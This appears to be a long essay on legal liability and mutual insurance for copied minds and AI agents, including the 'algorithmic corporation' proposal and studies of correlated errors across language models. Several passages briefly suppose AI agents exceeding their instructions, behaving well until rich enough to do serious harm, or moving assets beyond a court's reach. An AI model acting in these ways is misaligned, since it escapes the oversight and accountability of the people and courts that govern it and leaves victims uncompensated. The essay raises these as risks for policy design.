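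Feinberg said that a drunk driver who causes an accident is guilty of more than other drunk drivers, but not necessarily more guilty. Zimmerman similarly distinguishes how much someone is responsible from how many things they are responsible for. *Blameworthiness and Causal Outcomes* also argues that results don't affect how much blame a person deserves. Zimmerman extends his distinction to circumstances, arguing that someone who would freely have done the same wrong in the same circumstances is just as blameworthy as the person who did it, even if there is no act to blame them for.

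Copying strengthens the argument because copies can be tested, whereas we can usually only guess what a person would have done in someone else's place. Suppose Nora's clan took the version of East saved at the split, put 1,000 copies of it in East-2's job, and found that 900 of them forged invoices. It would be hard to claim that East-2 was an unusually bad copy.

But the drunk drivers all drove while drunk. The equivalent in the clan is a copy that forged an invoice that was then lost in the post. That copy made the same choice as East-2 and may well deserve the same blame. East-1 made no such choice. Having a disposition isn't the same as acting on it, and until someone acts they can still refuse. In the test, 100 copies refused, and nobody can say whether East-1 would have refused too.

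The argument also implies too much. If people deserved blame for everything they would do in some possible situation, almost everyone would be guilty of terrible things, and would also deserve credit for rescues they never carried out. A stranger who would have forged the invoices would be as guilty as East-2, and a copy that wouldn't have would be innocent. Belonging to the clan would therefore be evidence of a weakness, as the client's statistics already suggest, but not a reason for blame.

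However, the fraud gives East-1 a fairly good idea of what it would do when short of money and unsupervised, which most people never learn about themselves. If it takes an unsupervised job a month later and steals, it can't say it had no warning.

### When may a blameless copy have to pay?

Feinberg accepted that a group could sometimes be held liable for a member's crime even though the others had done nothing wrong. He thought this was a reasonable way to make groups police themselves only if their members already had strong solidarity and professional policing wasn't practical. He added that justice required members to expect such liability as part of their way of life and to have reasonable control over the people they were liable for.

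The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on Feinberg's account, members of a group have solidarity when their interests depend on one another, they care about one another, and they share good and bad fortune. Similarity alone is not enough. Families living in harsh conditions may meet this description, but a ship's crew may not. The US Navy sometimes cancels shore leave for a whole ship because of what a few sailors did, and the encyclopedia says this damages morale and usually fails.

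Nora's clan would largely fail Feinberg's conditions. The four copies remember the same childhood, but each keeps its own wages and has its own customers. Nobody told them they would have to pay for one another. West-1 had never seen East-2's books, while the shipping firm could have checked its own invoices. *Moral and Legal Responsibility (1990)* extends the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's criticism of criminal liability without fault to civil claims. It argues that the law fails to respect people as choosers when it imposes duties they can't reasonably fulfil, because they then can't predict when they will be liable. West-1 could not have predicted a $30,000 bill or reasonably prevented it.

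The copies could change this by sharing their profits, letting one another inspect their accounts, and telling customers that the clan guaranteed its members' work. A copy that earned more because of the clan's good reputation would also have less reason to complain if it lost something through the clan's bad luck.

A court could limit what the innocent copies owe to that benefit, unless they had promised to pay more. Suppose the clan's reputation had brought each of the three an extra $8,000. If each paid that much, the shipping firm would receive $24,000 from them and $10,000 from East-2, leaving it $66,000 short. The innocent copies would be no worse off than if they had worked under other names.

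### Can the original promise for its copies?

Suppose Nora signed a guarantee before her scan that each of her copies would cover losses caused by any other, up to $30,000. If the copies are Nora, they made the promise themselves. If they are new people, she is like a mother who takes out a loan in the name of a child who doesn't exist yet, and few people would hold the child to it.

The comparison with a child leaves out a lot. East remembers reading the guarantee, thinking it over and deciding it was fair. Because Nora signed before the copying, she had no reason to favour one copy over another. East may also have got its job because of the guarantee, and could have told the employer on its first day that it didn't accept the terms. Accepting the benefits looks like a better ground for holding East to the promise than any theory of identity.

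Courts would have to decide these cases without waiting for philosophers to agree. Toomey argues in *Legal Personal Identity* that private law already relies on something like a narrative theory, in which the stories people tell about their own lives make them who they are. Both copies tell the story of Nora's life up to the scan as their own, so on this theory both might be bound by her contracts. Courts have so far had no reason to decide what happens when two people have the same story.

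If Parfit is right that psychological connections weaken over time, a copy's promise might also lose force as the copy changes. But a guarantee that expired whenever a copy felt different would be useless to customers. A fairer rule would let the copy end the guarantee for future dealings, but the guarantee would still cover customers who had already relied on it.

Inherited consent would be much easier to defend if copies had a right to leave the clan. As with disowning a member, public notice would end a departing copy's liability only for later losses, so it couldn't avoid paying for earlier ones by leaving just before an arrest. It would also give up its share of the clan's profits.

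The right to leave may be worth little in practice. If the clan owns the hardware, a copy that leaves has nowhere to run, and if outside guarantors refuse anyone with Nora's history, the copy can't work. A copy made to run for a single day has no time to reconsider. A court relying on Nora's consent should therefore ask whether a copy could have left and kept running. If it couldn't, the guarantee rests on a choice that Nora made and her copy had no chance to revise.

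None of this applies to a copy that someone made without Nora's permission. Such a copy begins with no promise to keep, though it might make one later.

### Fines, suspension and deletion

A shared fine is easier to defend than the deletion of innocent copies. People often pay other people's debts, as co-signers do, and this doesn't reflect badly on them. But a co-signer can't serve the borrower's prison sentence. If liability can pass between people but guilt can't, a penalty meant to condemn should fall only on the wrongdoer.

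A fine can also compensate the shipping firm, which deleting West-1 would not do. A court can divide a fine, limit it, and return it after a mistake. The Qin judges who cleared Jiang of stealing an ox could order the fines returned, but they could only try to buy back his wife and children, who had been sold.

Pummer's account of concern for the future gives a good reason to reject the view that deleting a copy matters less than killing a human because other copies survive. On this account, a person should care about both successors before a split as they would about their own future self, but afterwards the successors should care about each other more like siblings. Nora might have taken comfort in knowing that one of her copies would survive, but West-1 is no longer in her position, and East-1's survival doesn't give West-1 any more life.

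An archive makes deletion less final, but a restarted West-1 would still lose any work done and friendships made since the last save. The archive doesn't protect West-1 without a firm promise to restart it.

Suspension is harsher than a fine and milder than deletion. When the authorities suspend a copy to check whether it has a dangerous fault, the suspension is like quarantine and doesn't imply guilt. It should then be short, and whoever benefits from the precaution should pay for the copy's lost time. If the authorities suspend the copy to punish its clan, they make an innocent person suffer to frighten others. Economic models treat that suffering as a loss, and many people think inflicting it is simply wrong.

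A fine can amount to deletion if the copy is poor. Suppose an em earns $1,000 a month and needs $900 to keep running. A $30,000 fine would take all its spare income for 25 years, and if the court demanded the money at once, the em would have to stop running. Courts often leave human debtors enough to live on, and a court that fined copies would need to leave them enough to cover their running costs.

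## Which forms of liability could a copy clan be given?

The law already has several ways to make one party pay for harm that another has done. Employers can be liable for what their employees do, partners can be liable for one another, and shareholders of some companies have had to pay more than they invested. Lawmakers could adapt any of these rules for copies, and their choice would largely determine whether victims are compensated and which copies go bankrupt.

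Suppose Nora's clan has grown to 100 copies. One of them, Ivy, drives a lorry by remote control and carelessly crashes it into a bakery, doing $1 million of damage. Ivy owns $10,000, and wealth in the clan is uneven:

| Number of copies | Each owns | Together |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 15 | $40,000 | $600,000 |
| 40, including Ivy | $10,000 | $400,000 |
| 40 | $5,000 | $200,000 |

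The clan has $2.2 million, more than twice the damage. But a bill of $10,000 would take everything from 80 of the 100 copies.

### An employer who pays

Under *vicarious liability*, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If Ivy works for a haulage firm, the baker can therefore sue both Ivy and the firm for the whole loss. If the firm has $600,000, the baker collects that and Ivy's $10,000, which leaves $390,000 of the loss uncovered. The firm's owners bear most of the loss, and the other 99 copies pay nothing.

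An employer usually isn't liable for harm an employee causes while pursuing private ends. Arbel and colleagues cite a 1995 decision in which a California court held that a hospital wasn't liable for an employee's sexual assault. East-2's fraud might be similar, because it served only East-2. The employer could still be liable for its own carelessness in choosing or supervising the copy.

Employers can escape liability by giving dangerous work to somebody with less money. *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1991) reports that after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, to protect itself from claims, Shell announced plans to have independent contractors carry its crude oil. A copy clan could easily do the same. If a rich copy told Ivy to start another copy and have it drive, Ivy would be the obvious employer, and the baker would find only $10,000 to collect.

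### Each copy liable for the whole

Under *joint and several liability*, the baker can demand the whole sum from any member of the clan. Whoever pays can then claim *contribution*, a share of the cost, from the others. The baker would probably take Ivy's $10,000 and then collect $198,000 from each of the five richest copies, leaving each with $2,000.

Suppose the law splits the loss equally, $10,000 to each of the 100 copies. The five can recover $740,000 from the others through contribution, but they can't get more than $5,000 from each of the poorest, so they still lose $50,000 each. The baker receives the full $1 million either way. Contribution saves the five rich copies from near ruin by taking everything from 79 innocent ones. If the court lets every innocent copy keep its first $5,000, none of them loses everything, but the five lose $129,000 each.

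Business partners are normally liable in the same way for their firm's debts. Unlike relatives, they choose one another and can agree in advance how to divide a loss. If Nora's copies agreed to pay in proportion to their wealth, each innocent copy would lose about 45 per cent of what it owned. Rich copies might refuse those terms unless they also received more of the profits, which is how Hansmann and Kraakman expect wealthy shareholders to react to a larger risk.

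Such an agreement doesn't bind the baker, who can still collect from the five richest copies and leave them to seek repayment from the rest. A rich copy could save up to $198,000 by moving its savings out of reach before the baker sued. The baker wouldn't lose money, since the other copies could cover the missing amount, so the copies would have good reason to check one another's accounts. The poorest copies would have less reason to prevent a very large accident, because they would lose the same $5,000 whether the damage was $1 million or $10 million.

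### Each copy liable for a share

Most companies have *limited liability*, so shareholders can lose only what they invested. Hansmann and Kraakman argue that this makes dangerous businesses look more profitable than they are, because victims bear part of the cost, and that it gives owners too little reason to prevent accidents. They propose *pro rata liability*, under which shareholders pay whatever the company can't, each in proportion to their shares.

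One of their examples is a hotel company in which a wealthy investor owns 5 per cent and two hoteliers with little money own the rest. A fire does $200 million more damage than the company can pay for. Under joint and several liability the investor could owe all $200 million, but under the pro rata rule the investor owes $10 million and the victims lose whatever the hoteliers can't pay. The advantage of the pro rata rule is that shareholders don't need to investigate one another's wealth, so people can go on trading shares freely.

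Hansmann and Kraakman would apply the rule only to claims by people like the baker, who never agreed to deal with the company. Lenders can ask for higher interest or a personal guarantee, so the usual limit on liability would still apply to their claims. In Nora's clan, the shipping firm could have asked for a guarantee before it hired East-2.

American banking used a compromise between limited and unlimited liability from the 1860s to the 1930s. Under *double liability*, a shareholder in a failed national bank could lose the investment and also owe up to the face value of the shares. Someone who bought $100 of shares at face value could lose $200.

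Suppose Ivy drove for a company that the clan owned, and every copy had invested a tenth of its wealth in the company. The company has $220,000, and Ivy has $9,000 outside it. The table compares these rules with two that ignore shareholdings and make every copy liable because it descends from Nora.

| Rule | Baker receives | Each of the five richest loses | Innocent copies left with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
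| Limited liability | $229,000 | $20,000 | 0 |
| Double liability | $448,000 | $40,000 | 0 |
| Pro rata, by shareholding | $1,000,000 | about $90,000 | 0 |
| Descent: joint and several, with equal contribution | $1,000,000 | $50,000 | 79 |
| Descent: equal shares only | $800,000 | $10,000 | 79 |

Shareholders can sell an investment that worries them, and those who invested more owe more. Copies held liable because they descend from Nora have neither protection. Dividing the bill equally therefore hurts the poorest copies most, and if nobody has to cover their unpaid shares, the baker isn't paid in full.

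It also gives the clan an odd way to save money. If the copies made 100 penniless new members before the court divided the bill, each share would fall from $10,000 to $5,000, and the baker would get $505,000 instead of $800,000.

Under the shareholding rule, a rich copy could try to give its shares to someone poor before it had to pay. Hansmann and Kraakman considered several dates for deciding who counts as a shareholder. The date of the harm is hard to evade but may be impossible to determine, as with asbestos, which injures people over ten or twenty years. The date of the court's judgment is clear, but it gives shareholders plenty of time to get rid of their shares. They settled on the earliest of three events: the victims sue, the managers learn that claims are very likely, or the company dissolves without a successor. In Ivy's case, that would be roughly the day of the crash.

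Ordinary owners who want to hide shares have to find a poor person they trust to hold them. A copy could instead make a new copy with no money, which would probably want the same things done with the proceeds. Courts would have to treat transfers within a clan as suspiciously as they already treat gifts between relatives just before a bankruptcy.

Collecting from many shareholders may also be expensive. LoPucki's *Against Limited Liability* objects that pro rata liability could require thousands of lawsuits, and proposes instead suing whoever controlled the company at the time of the wrongful act. Hansmann and Kraakman think the cost is manageable, because bankruptcy trustees already collect debts from thousands of people, and a court could charge the expense to shareholders who contest their bills and lose. This problem would be small in a clan of 100 copies, but LoPucki's rule could still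 be useful because it would reach a rich copy that gave Ivy orders without owning shares.

### Does liability make owners more careful?

Some of the best evidence on how personal liability affects risk-taking comes from bankers in nineteenth-century New England. New laws had put a wife's property beyond the reach of her husband's creditors, so bankers who married after the change had less to lose than those who married before. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compares banks run by the two groups between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more relative to their own capital, recorded losses later, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878.

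Men who married later may have differed in other ways, such as age. But the effects were greatest among the bankers whose liability had fallen most, which suggests that liability itself mattered. Caution could also do harm if it kept money from useful businesses. Koudijs and colleagues looked for this harm in about 1,000 firms from the 1870 census, using steam power as an example of an expensive new technology. Firms were more likely to use steam in counties with more banking capital, but it made no difference whether the local bankers had married before or after the laws. This is reassuring, although steam engines were only one kind of investment.

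Companies also reorganise themselves to avoid liability. Hansmann and Kraakman cite a study by Ringleb and Wiggins, who found that small-firm formation increased noticeably in hazardous industries relative to industry in general between 1967 and 1980. Small firms have fewer assets for victims to claim. The study doesn't report how many of these firms were subsidiaries of larger companies, so it can't show how often they had a rich owner.

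Unlike the New England bankers, the investors known as Names at Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, mostly did not make the decisions they were liable for. They pledged their personal wealth behind policies that professional underwriters wrote on their behalf. Each Name owed only their own share of the losses, but there was no limit on the amount. The market lost billions of pounds in the late 1980s and early 1990s, partly on asbestos claims under policies from decades earlier, and some Names were ruined.

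A new Name could owe money on these old policies because each year's investors normally took over the previous year's outstanding claims in return for a payment that turned out to be far too small. In 1994 Lloyd's began admitting companies with limited liability as members.

Unlimited liability could do little to make the Names at Lloyd's careful because they had so little say over the risks. Most of Ivy's relatives would be in the same position unless the clan let them inspect one another's work. A new copy made liable for everything the clan had done before would be like a Name who joined just before the asbestos claims arrived.

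### A company run by AI agents

The forms described so far assume that a court can tell who acted and that the actor has a name and some property. Neither assumption holds for AI agents today. Arbel and colleagues divide the problem in two. *Thin identity* links each thing an AI does to a human who can be held responsible for it. *Thick identity* sorts AIs into lasting units, each with consistent goals, so that a penalty falls on whatever made the decision.

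They think the law needs both, because owners often can't foresee or supervise what their agents do. They compare this to a Walmart employee who commits murder. If the law could punish only Walmart, it would do little to stop employees who had their own reasons to kill.

Their proposed *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, would work like this:

1. Humans register a company and disclose that they own it.
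2. They give an AI manager a secret digital key. The law treats an act as the company's only if somebody signs it with that key or with a permission derived from it.
3. The manager gives other AIs limited permissions. One might be able to inspect network settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100.
4. A bank or customer checks each signature against a public register, which takes a fraction of a second.
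5. If something goes wrong, investigators trace the permission back to the company and its owners.

A victim would sue the company and collect damages from its assets. The owners would normally lose only what they had invested, which Arbel and colleagues hope will encourage people to use the form. Courts could hold the owners personally liable if they had put too little money into the company, mixed its funds with their own, or used it to hide a fraud.

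The company couldn't defend itself by saying that one of its AIs had exceeded its instructions, as a human employer sometimes can. But an unsigned act would not count as the company's. A bank can refuse an unsigned payment order, whereas the baker had no chance to check Ivy's signature before the lorry came through the window. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary use of A-corps won't protect strangers. They would eventually require agents that act in public to work through an A-corp, and require businesses to check the agents' credentials. Businesses that failed to check might share liability.

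### Should liability follow ownership or descent?

An A-corp groups agents by who controls a pool of money, whether or not they are copies of the same model. Arbel and colleagues imagine two instances of one model, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. The Istanbul agent holds the key to an A-corp. If it gives the other agent full control, that agent may spend the money on the Copenhagen flight, so the Istanbul agent would be wiser to offer it a small job first and add permissions as trust grows.

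Arbel and colleagues expect this caution to sort AIs into companies whose members want compatible things. Companies that shared control carelessly would run out of money and computing power. No outsider would need to decide how many agents there were or which of them were the same.

Copies might not trust one another even if their goals sounded identical. They can share control if each wants users to get help, but may compete if each wants to be the one who helps. Liability by descent would make the Istanbul agent pay for the Copenhagen agent's fraud in either case, even if it had no influence over the fraud. Records of descent would still help to find other agents with the same fault.

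The amount a victim receives would depend heavily on how the copies divided their money among companies. If all 100 copies in Ivy's clan kept their money in a single A-corp, the baker would get the full $1 million and the copies would have $1.2 million left. If Ivy instead drove for a separate A-corp that owned $10,000, the baker would get $10,000 and the clan would save $990,000.

Arbel and colleagues doubt that AIs would set up a company for every instance, because registration and capital cost money and splitting up would get in the way of their work. They point out that AT&T hasn't created millions of subsidiaries to talk to its customers. But a clan could limit its liability with just one underfunded company that did its most dangerous work. Hansmann and Kraakman report that tobacco and hazardous-waste firms had already put such work into separate subsidiaries. The A-corp would therefore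 need minimum capital or insurance that rose with the danger, or courts that readily made its owners pay.

Owners could also take the money out as dividends and close the company before anyone sued. American states commonly let victims pursue former shareholders for three to five years after a company dissolves. That would be long enough to sue over a lorry crash, but not over a product that makes people ill 20 years later.

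### Objections to the algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues argue that a fine can deter software that feels no fear if the software pursues goals and adjusts when an option becomes less attractive, as agents already do when a tool is slow or expensive. They built an online simulation in which readers can watch language models respond to changing legal penalties. The simulation supports their claim but doesn't settle it, because responding to a penalty written into a simulation is easier than noticing one during a real job.

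A second worry is that an AI might behave well until its company was rich enough to do serious harm. Arbel and colleagues answer that courts could watch and confiscate property held in A-corps, and that AIs with a legal way to prosper would have less to gain from breaking the law. Other A-corps that depended on trade would also have a reason to resist a rogue. They don't claim that these checks would be enough on their own. Confiscation also works only if the AI can't first move its assets beyond the court's reach.

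Successful A-corps might also come to own much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues point out that AI companies may collect the profits even without A-corps, and that governments could tax A-corps and share out the proceeds. Such a tax depends on humans keeping enough political power to impose it.

Other legal scholars have been less willing to let AIs have companies. According to Arbel and colleagues, LoPucki earlier argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because they would be useful mainly to criminals. Arbel and colleagues also cite Maarten Herbosch, who argued in 2025 that agents needed to consult humans so often that there was little reason to treat them as legal persons. They think improvements in the agents have already made his argument look dated.

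### Agents that create agents

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI agents remain property. An independent register would list every agent as a legal object attached to at least one identified person or company. The paper's definition of an agent expressly includes agents made by other agents, including copies of their makers. Software would check each act against the agent's legal permissions as it happened, and those permissions could be withdrawn at any time.

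They also argue that owners can't avoid liability by saying that an agent surprised them. Agents have sometimes exceeded their instructions in published incidents, so owners should expect harm of that general kind even if they couldn't have predicted the particular act. Similarly, after East-2's fraud, a person who ordered another copy from the same saved file could hardly call a second fraud unforeseeable.

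Blycha and colleagues say it is an open question whether the person responsible for the agent that directs a swarm should be *strictly liable*, meaning liable even without having been careless. They warn that such a rule could discourage people from using agents unless it came with ways to trace, limit and insure the risk. It would, however, prevent the trick with Ivy and the second driver, because whoever was at the top of the chain would be liable, however many copies came in between.

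For software, the top of the chain would be a human or a company, but for an em with legal rights of its own, it might be another em with $10,000.

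## Can copies insure one another when they share the same faults?

Suppose 10,000 copies of Nora insure one another through a clan fund, and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of causing $100,000 of harm. A premium of $1,000 each brings in $10 million, enough to pay for the 100 losses expected. If one copy's losses are unrelated to another's, the number of losses will fall between about 80 and 120 in 19 years out of 20, so a small reserve can cover the excess.

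Copies of one mind may also go wrong together. Suppose that each year there is a one-in-eleven chance that something brings out a weakness they share and 11 per cent of them cause harm, and that in other years none do. Each copy's risk still averages 1 per cent a year, but a bad year costs $110 million. The fund needs eleven years of premiums to save that much, and there is a 61 per cent chance that the first bad year comes sooner.

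### Why more members don't help

The correlation *r* between two members' losses is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the members always have losses together. If *s*² is the variance of one member's loss (the average squared distance from its mean) and *n* is the number of members, the variance of the average loss per member is

*s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

The variance of the total loss is the sum of *n* terms of *s*², one for each member, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *rs*², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average loss, *rs*² + (1 − *r*)*s*²/*n*. As the fund grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, leaving *rs*².

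If we count a $100,000 loss as 1, *s*² is 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099. With 10,000 independent copies, the standard deviation of the average loss (the square root of its variance) is about 0.001, or $100 per copy. In the example with the bad year, *r* is about 0.1 and the standard deviation is about 0.0315, or $3,150 per copy, which is about three times the expected loss.

| Copies in the fund | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.1 |
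|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1,000 | $1,400 | $3,290 |
| 10,000 | $100 | $1,000 | $3,150 |
| 1,000,000 | $10 | $1,000 | $3,150 |

At a correlation of 0.1, a million copies spread their risk no better than ten independent people would. Correlation leaves the average harm unchanged but makes more of it arrive at once, when the fund may not have the money to cover it.

### Which losses would copies share?

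Having the same character doesn't by itself make copies suffer losses at the same time, just as identical dice still land independently. If everyone knew that each copy of Nora had a 1 per cent chance of making a costly slip each year, and that the slips were unrelated, the fund would work well.

Mutual insurance works less well when nobody knows whether the copies share a fault. In the earlier example, where one clan in a hundred has a hidden fault, an insurer that can't tell which kind of clan it is dealing with faces a correlation of about 0.13 between two copies' losses. Losses are also correlated when one event, such as an attack, affects every copy at once.

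| Risk | Would losses come together? | Could a clan fund cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Road accidents, or a dispute with one local client | Rarely | Yes |
| A fault that began in one small branch | Only within the branch | Yes, with a moderate reserve |
| An undiscovered flaw in Nora | Across the whole clan | Only with outside help |
| A trick or attack that works on one copy | Across the whole clan, perhaps within hours | Only with outside help |
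| A new situation that every copy misjudges | Among copies doing the same work | Only if few copies do that work |

An attack is the worst case for the fund because the attacker chooses the timing. A swindler who finds a story that fools West-1 can tell it to every other copy the same afternoon. A new situation does less damage if the copies have different jobs. If a tax rule that Nora never understood starts to matter, all the bookkeepers will get it wrong, but the copies who teach piano won't be affected. The Thai borrowers had a milder version of this problem, because their bad years tended to coincide.

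### How often do AI models make the same mistake?

Nobody can measure shared faults in copied people, but researchers have measured them in language models. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random.

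Three studies from 2026 report correlations between models' errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) uses tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. *Hidden Clones* (2026) covers 17 models that answer questions about images. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) covers 15 small models estimating quantities that can only be guessed at roughly. The studies measure errors differently, so the rows of the table aren't directly comparable.

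| Study | Same model, run again | Different models, same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| *Hidden Clones* | not measured | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 0.91 | about 0.59, with no clear family effect | about 0.59 |

At a correlation of 0.91, thirty answers from one model are equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers. Averaging them reduced the error by only 1.7 per cent in the typical case. If the answers had been independent and had erred equally often in both directions on each question, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 per cent. Debate among the instances made their answers much more alike but did not change their shared error.

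More capable models make fewer mistakes, but copies share a larger proportion of the mistakes that remain. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, had three instances of a model each infer a teammate's hidden traits. GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 only 11 per cent. But all three instances of GPT-5.4-mini were wrong 16 per cent of the time, and all three of Claude Opus 5.5 were wrong 9 per cent of the time. If the errors had been independent, those figures would have been 3.4 and 0.15 per cent. An insurer that paid out only when all three failed, and assumed independence, would charge about one sixtieth of the right premium for Claude Opus 5.5.

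Mixing model families is better than using one, but the gain is unreliable. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of a Gemma model and a larger Qwen model were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

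Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better predictor of shared failure than who made the models. They measured how alike 38 models write by how much space a compression program saved when it stored two models' texts together. The pairs that wrote least alike still failed together more often than chance predicts, but the excess was about half that of the pairs that wrote most alike.

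These figures probably overstate the correlation between insured losses, because every model in a test answers the same questions, while agents at work mostly face different ones. Suppose two instances meet the same situation a tenth of the time, and their losses have a correlation of 0.9 when they do and are independent otherwise. The overall correlation is then 0.09, still almost as high as the one that ruined the clan fund in the example. An insurer would need to know how often working agents meet the same situation, which none of these studies measured.

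### Shipowners who pay for one another's accidents

Shipowners insure one another against claims for oil spills, collisions and injured crew through *protection and indemnity clubs*, which they run together. Each owner pays a premium, known as a call. If claims turn out higher than expected, the club can demand a *supplementary call* from everyone who was a member that year, however safe their own ships were.

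A shipowner who leaves can make one last payment, a *release call*, and owe nothing more. The Swedish Club's *P&I Insurance* (2026) sets this at 15 per cent of the owner's call for the 2026/27 policy year, or about $150,000 on a $1 million call. A clan could charge copies a similar fee to discourage them from leaving just before a bad year, without binding them for life.

Supplementary calls are uncommon. The Swedish Club closed 2023/24 without one and aims to make none in 2026/27. The London P&I Club announced calls for three policy years, 2019/20 to 2021/22, after losses on its insurance business and very high claims. Maritime Risk International's *London results* reports that the club had last made such a call in 2008, during the financial crisis. Clubs avoid most calls by holding reserves. West P&I, for example, has a free reserve of $376.8 million.

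Twelve clubs also belong to the International Group of P&I Clubs, which covers about 90 per cent of the world's ocean-going tonnage according to Intelligent Insurer's *International Group signs off reinsurance cover for 2026/27* (2025). They divide large claims in layers, and Skuld, one of the clubs, gives these amounts for 2026/27:

| Part of the claim | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $10 million | The shipowner's own club |
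| $10 million to $100 million | All the clubs, partly through a reinsurer they own |
| $100 million to $2.35 billion | Mostly commercial reinsurers |
| $2.35 billion to $3.35 billion | A further reinsurance policy |

There are lower limits for some claims, including $1 billion for oil pollution.

This works because ships in different oceans usually have accidents for different reasons. The reinsurers are more careful about risks that could affect thousands of ships at once. West P&I's *Group Reinsurance Rates 2026/27* describes most of their cover as free and unlimited, with exceptions for malicious cyber attacks, Covid-19 and pandemics. The clubs buy a limited amount of cover for those risks and, as the UK P&I Club explains, share any shortfall among themselves. A copy clan would have the same gap in its reinsurance, and the excepted risks might be its main ones.

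### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

American nuclear operators also pay for one another's accidents, under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator owes up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5 per cent surcharge, in instalments of at most about $25 million a year. These amounts date from 2023. The scheme covers about 95 reactors, so the payments could raise some $15 billion. A company with 20 reactors could owe more than $3 billion for an accident at a plant it had no connection with. No accident has yet triggered the payments.

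After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the operators had a further reason to care about one another, because another accident anywhere might have turned the public against every plant. The political scientist Joseph Rees named his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) after this situation. Within months of the accident, the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams, including staff from other companies, to inspect each plant.

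The institute keeps its reports confidential but tells the companies' chief executives how their plants compare, so a badly run plant embarrasses its boss in front of the other chief executives. The mutual company that insures the operators against damage to their plants also considers the institute's grades when it sets premiums.

Rees's account suggests that peer pressure relies partly on outside enforcement. The institute had warned the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania about its management for years, but real change came only after the federal regulator shut the plant in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. The threat of the regulator gave the institute much of its influence, as the police did for the household groups in colonial Taiwan.

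A clan would need inspectors from other lineages, since copies tend to overlook the same things. The institute also tells all the other plants when one has a problem, and a clan could adopt that practice more easily.

Suppose the 1,100 losses in the clan's bad year arrive evenly over twelve months. If the clan finds the cause after one month and every copy stops the risky work, it has about 92 losses, costing $9 million, which one year's premiums would cover. A warning would not help if an attack reached every copy on the same day.

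The nuclear scheme has a correlation problem too, because an accident can reduce the income of the companies that have to pay for it. By May 2012, 14 months after the Fukushima accident, Japan had no reactor running. Similarly, the copies might lose their customers over a scandal in Nora's clan in the same year they have to pay more into the fund.

### Reserves, reinsurance, caps and a public backstop

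To be sure of surviving a bad year, the clan in the example would need $110 million in reserve from the start, or $11,000 per copy. Ems that earn barely enough to run couldn't save that much quickly. A guarantor in Hanson's scheme would have to hold a similar reserve or charge the clan much more.

Groups can still help their members through a shared disaster if it hits some harder than others. In *Formation and Evolution of Beliefs*, Gong, Hu and Zhang (2023) cite research finding that death rates in the Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961 rose less in counties with stronger clans, where relatives lent to one another and village leaders hid grain from officials or resisted handing it over. Lending depended on somebody still having something to lend, while resistance reduced the loss itself. A group of copies could likewise do more by fixing a shared fault than by sharing the losses it causes.

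Unrelated clans could insure one another against bad years through a reinsurer. Suppose 100 clans like Nora's each have a one in eleven chance of a bad year, independently of the rest. In most years, between four and fifteen will have one. If all 100 share the bill, each pays between about $4 million and $17 million in those years, instead of nothing in most years and $110 million in a bad one. The reinsurer would need a reliable register of descent, because two clans that both go back to Nora would have their bad years together.

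Unrelated ems would still share some risks, such as a bug in the emulation software or a recession. For AI models, the gain from pooling different families may be small. If insured losses were as correlated as the errors Liu measured, pooling any number of families instead of many instances of one model would reduce the standard deviation of losses by at most 17 per cent.

The fund could cap what it pays in a year. With a cap of $30 million, victims in the bad year would get 27 cents for every dollar they lost. The cap would protect the fund but leave victims to bear the rest, so customers would need to know about it beforehand. Another kind of cap would limit any one clan's share of a particular job. No single fault could then spoil most of a country's bookkeeping, but employers would have to hire some copies they thought less able. Hanson expects a small number of clans to do most of the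 work, so this limit might be expensive.

A government can pay losses that private insurers can't, because it can borrow after a disaster and spread the cost over many years. Britain set up Pool Re, a shared reinsurer for terrorism, in 1993 after bombings in London drove reinsurers away, and the United States passed a similar law in 2002. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the US government also promised money at first, but payments from nuclear operators largely replaced that promise from the 1970s.

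A clan that expected a free rescue would have less reason to test its copies or give them varied jobs, so the state would have to charge for the cover. Even the state would struggle if a few clans paid most of its taxes, because its revenue would fall in the same year it had to pay out.

### How insurers were treating AI in 2025 and 2026

Most business policies written before the spread of generative AI covered its use without mentioning it, but insurers have begun to exclude it. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* describes an "absolute" exclusion that the insurer Berkley introduced for several kinds of liability cover in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* reports that AIG and Great American also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims.

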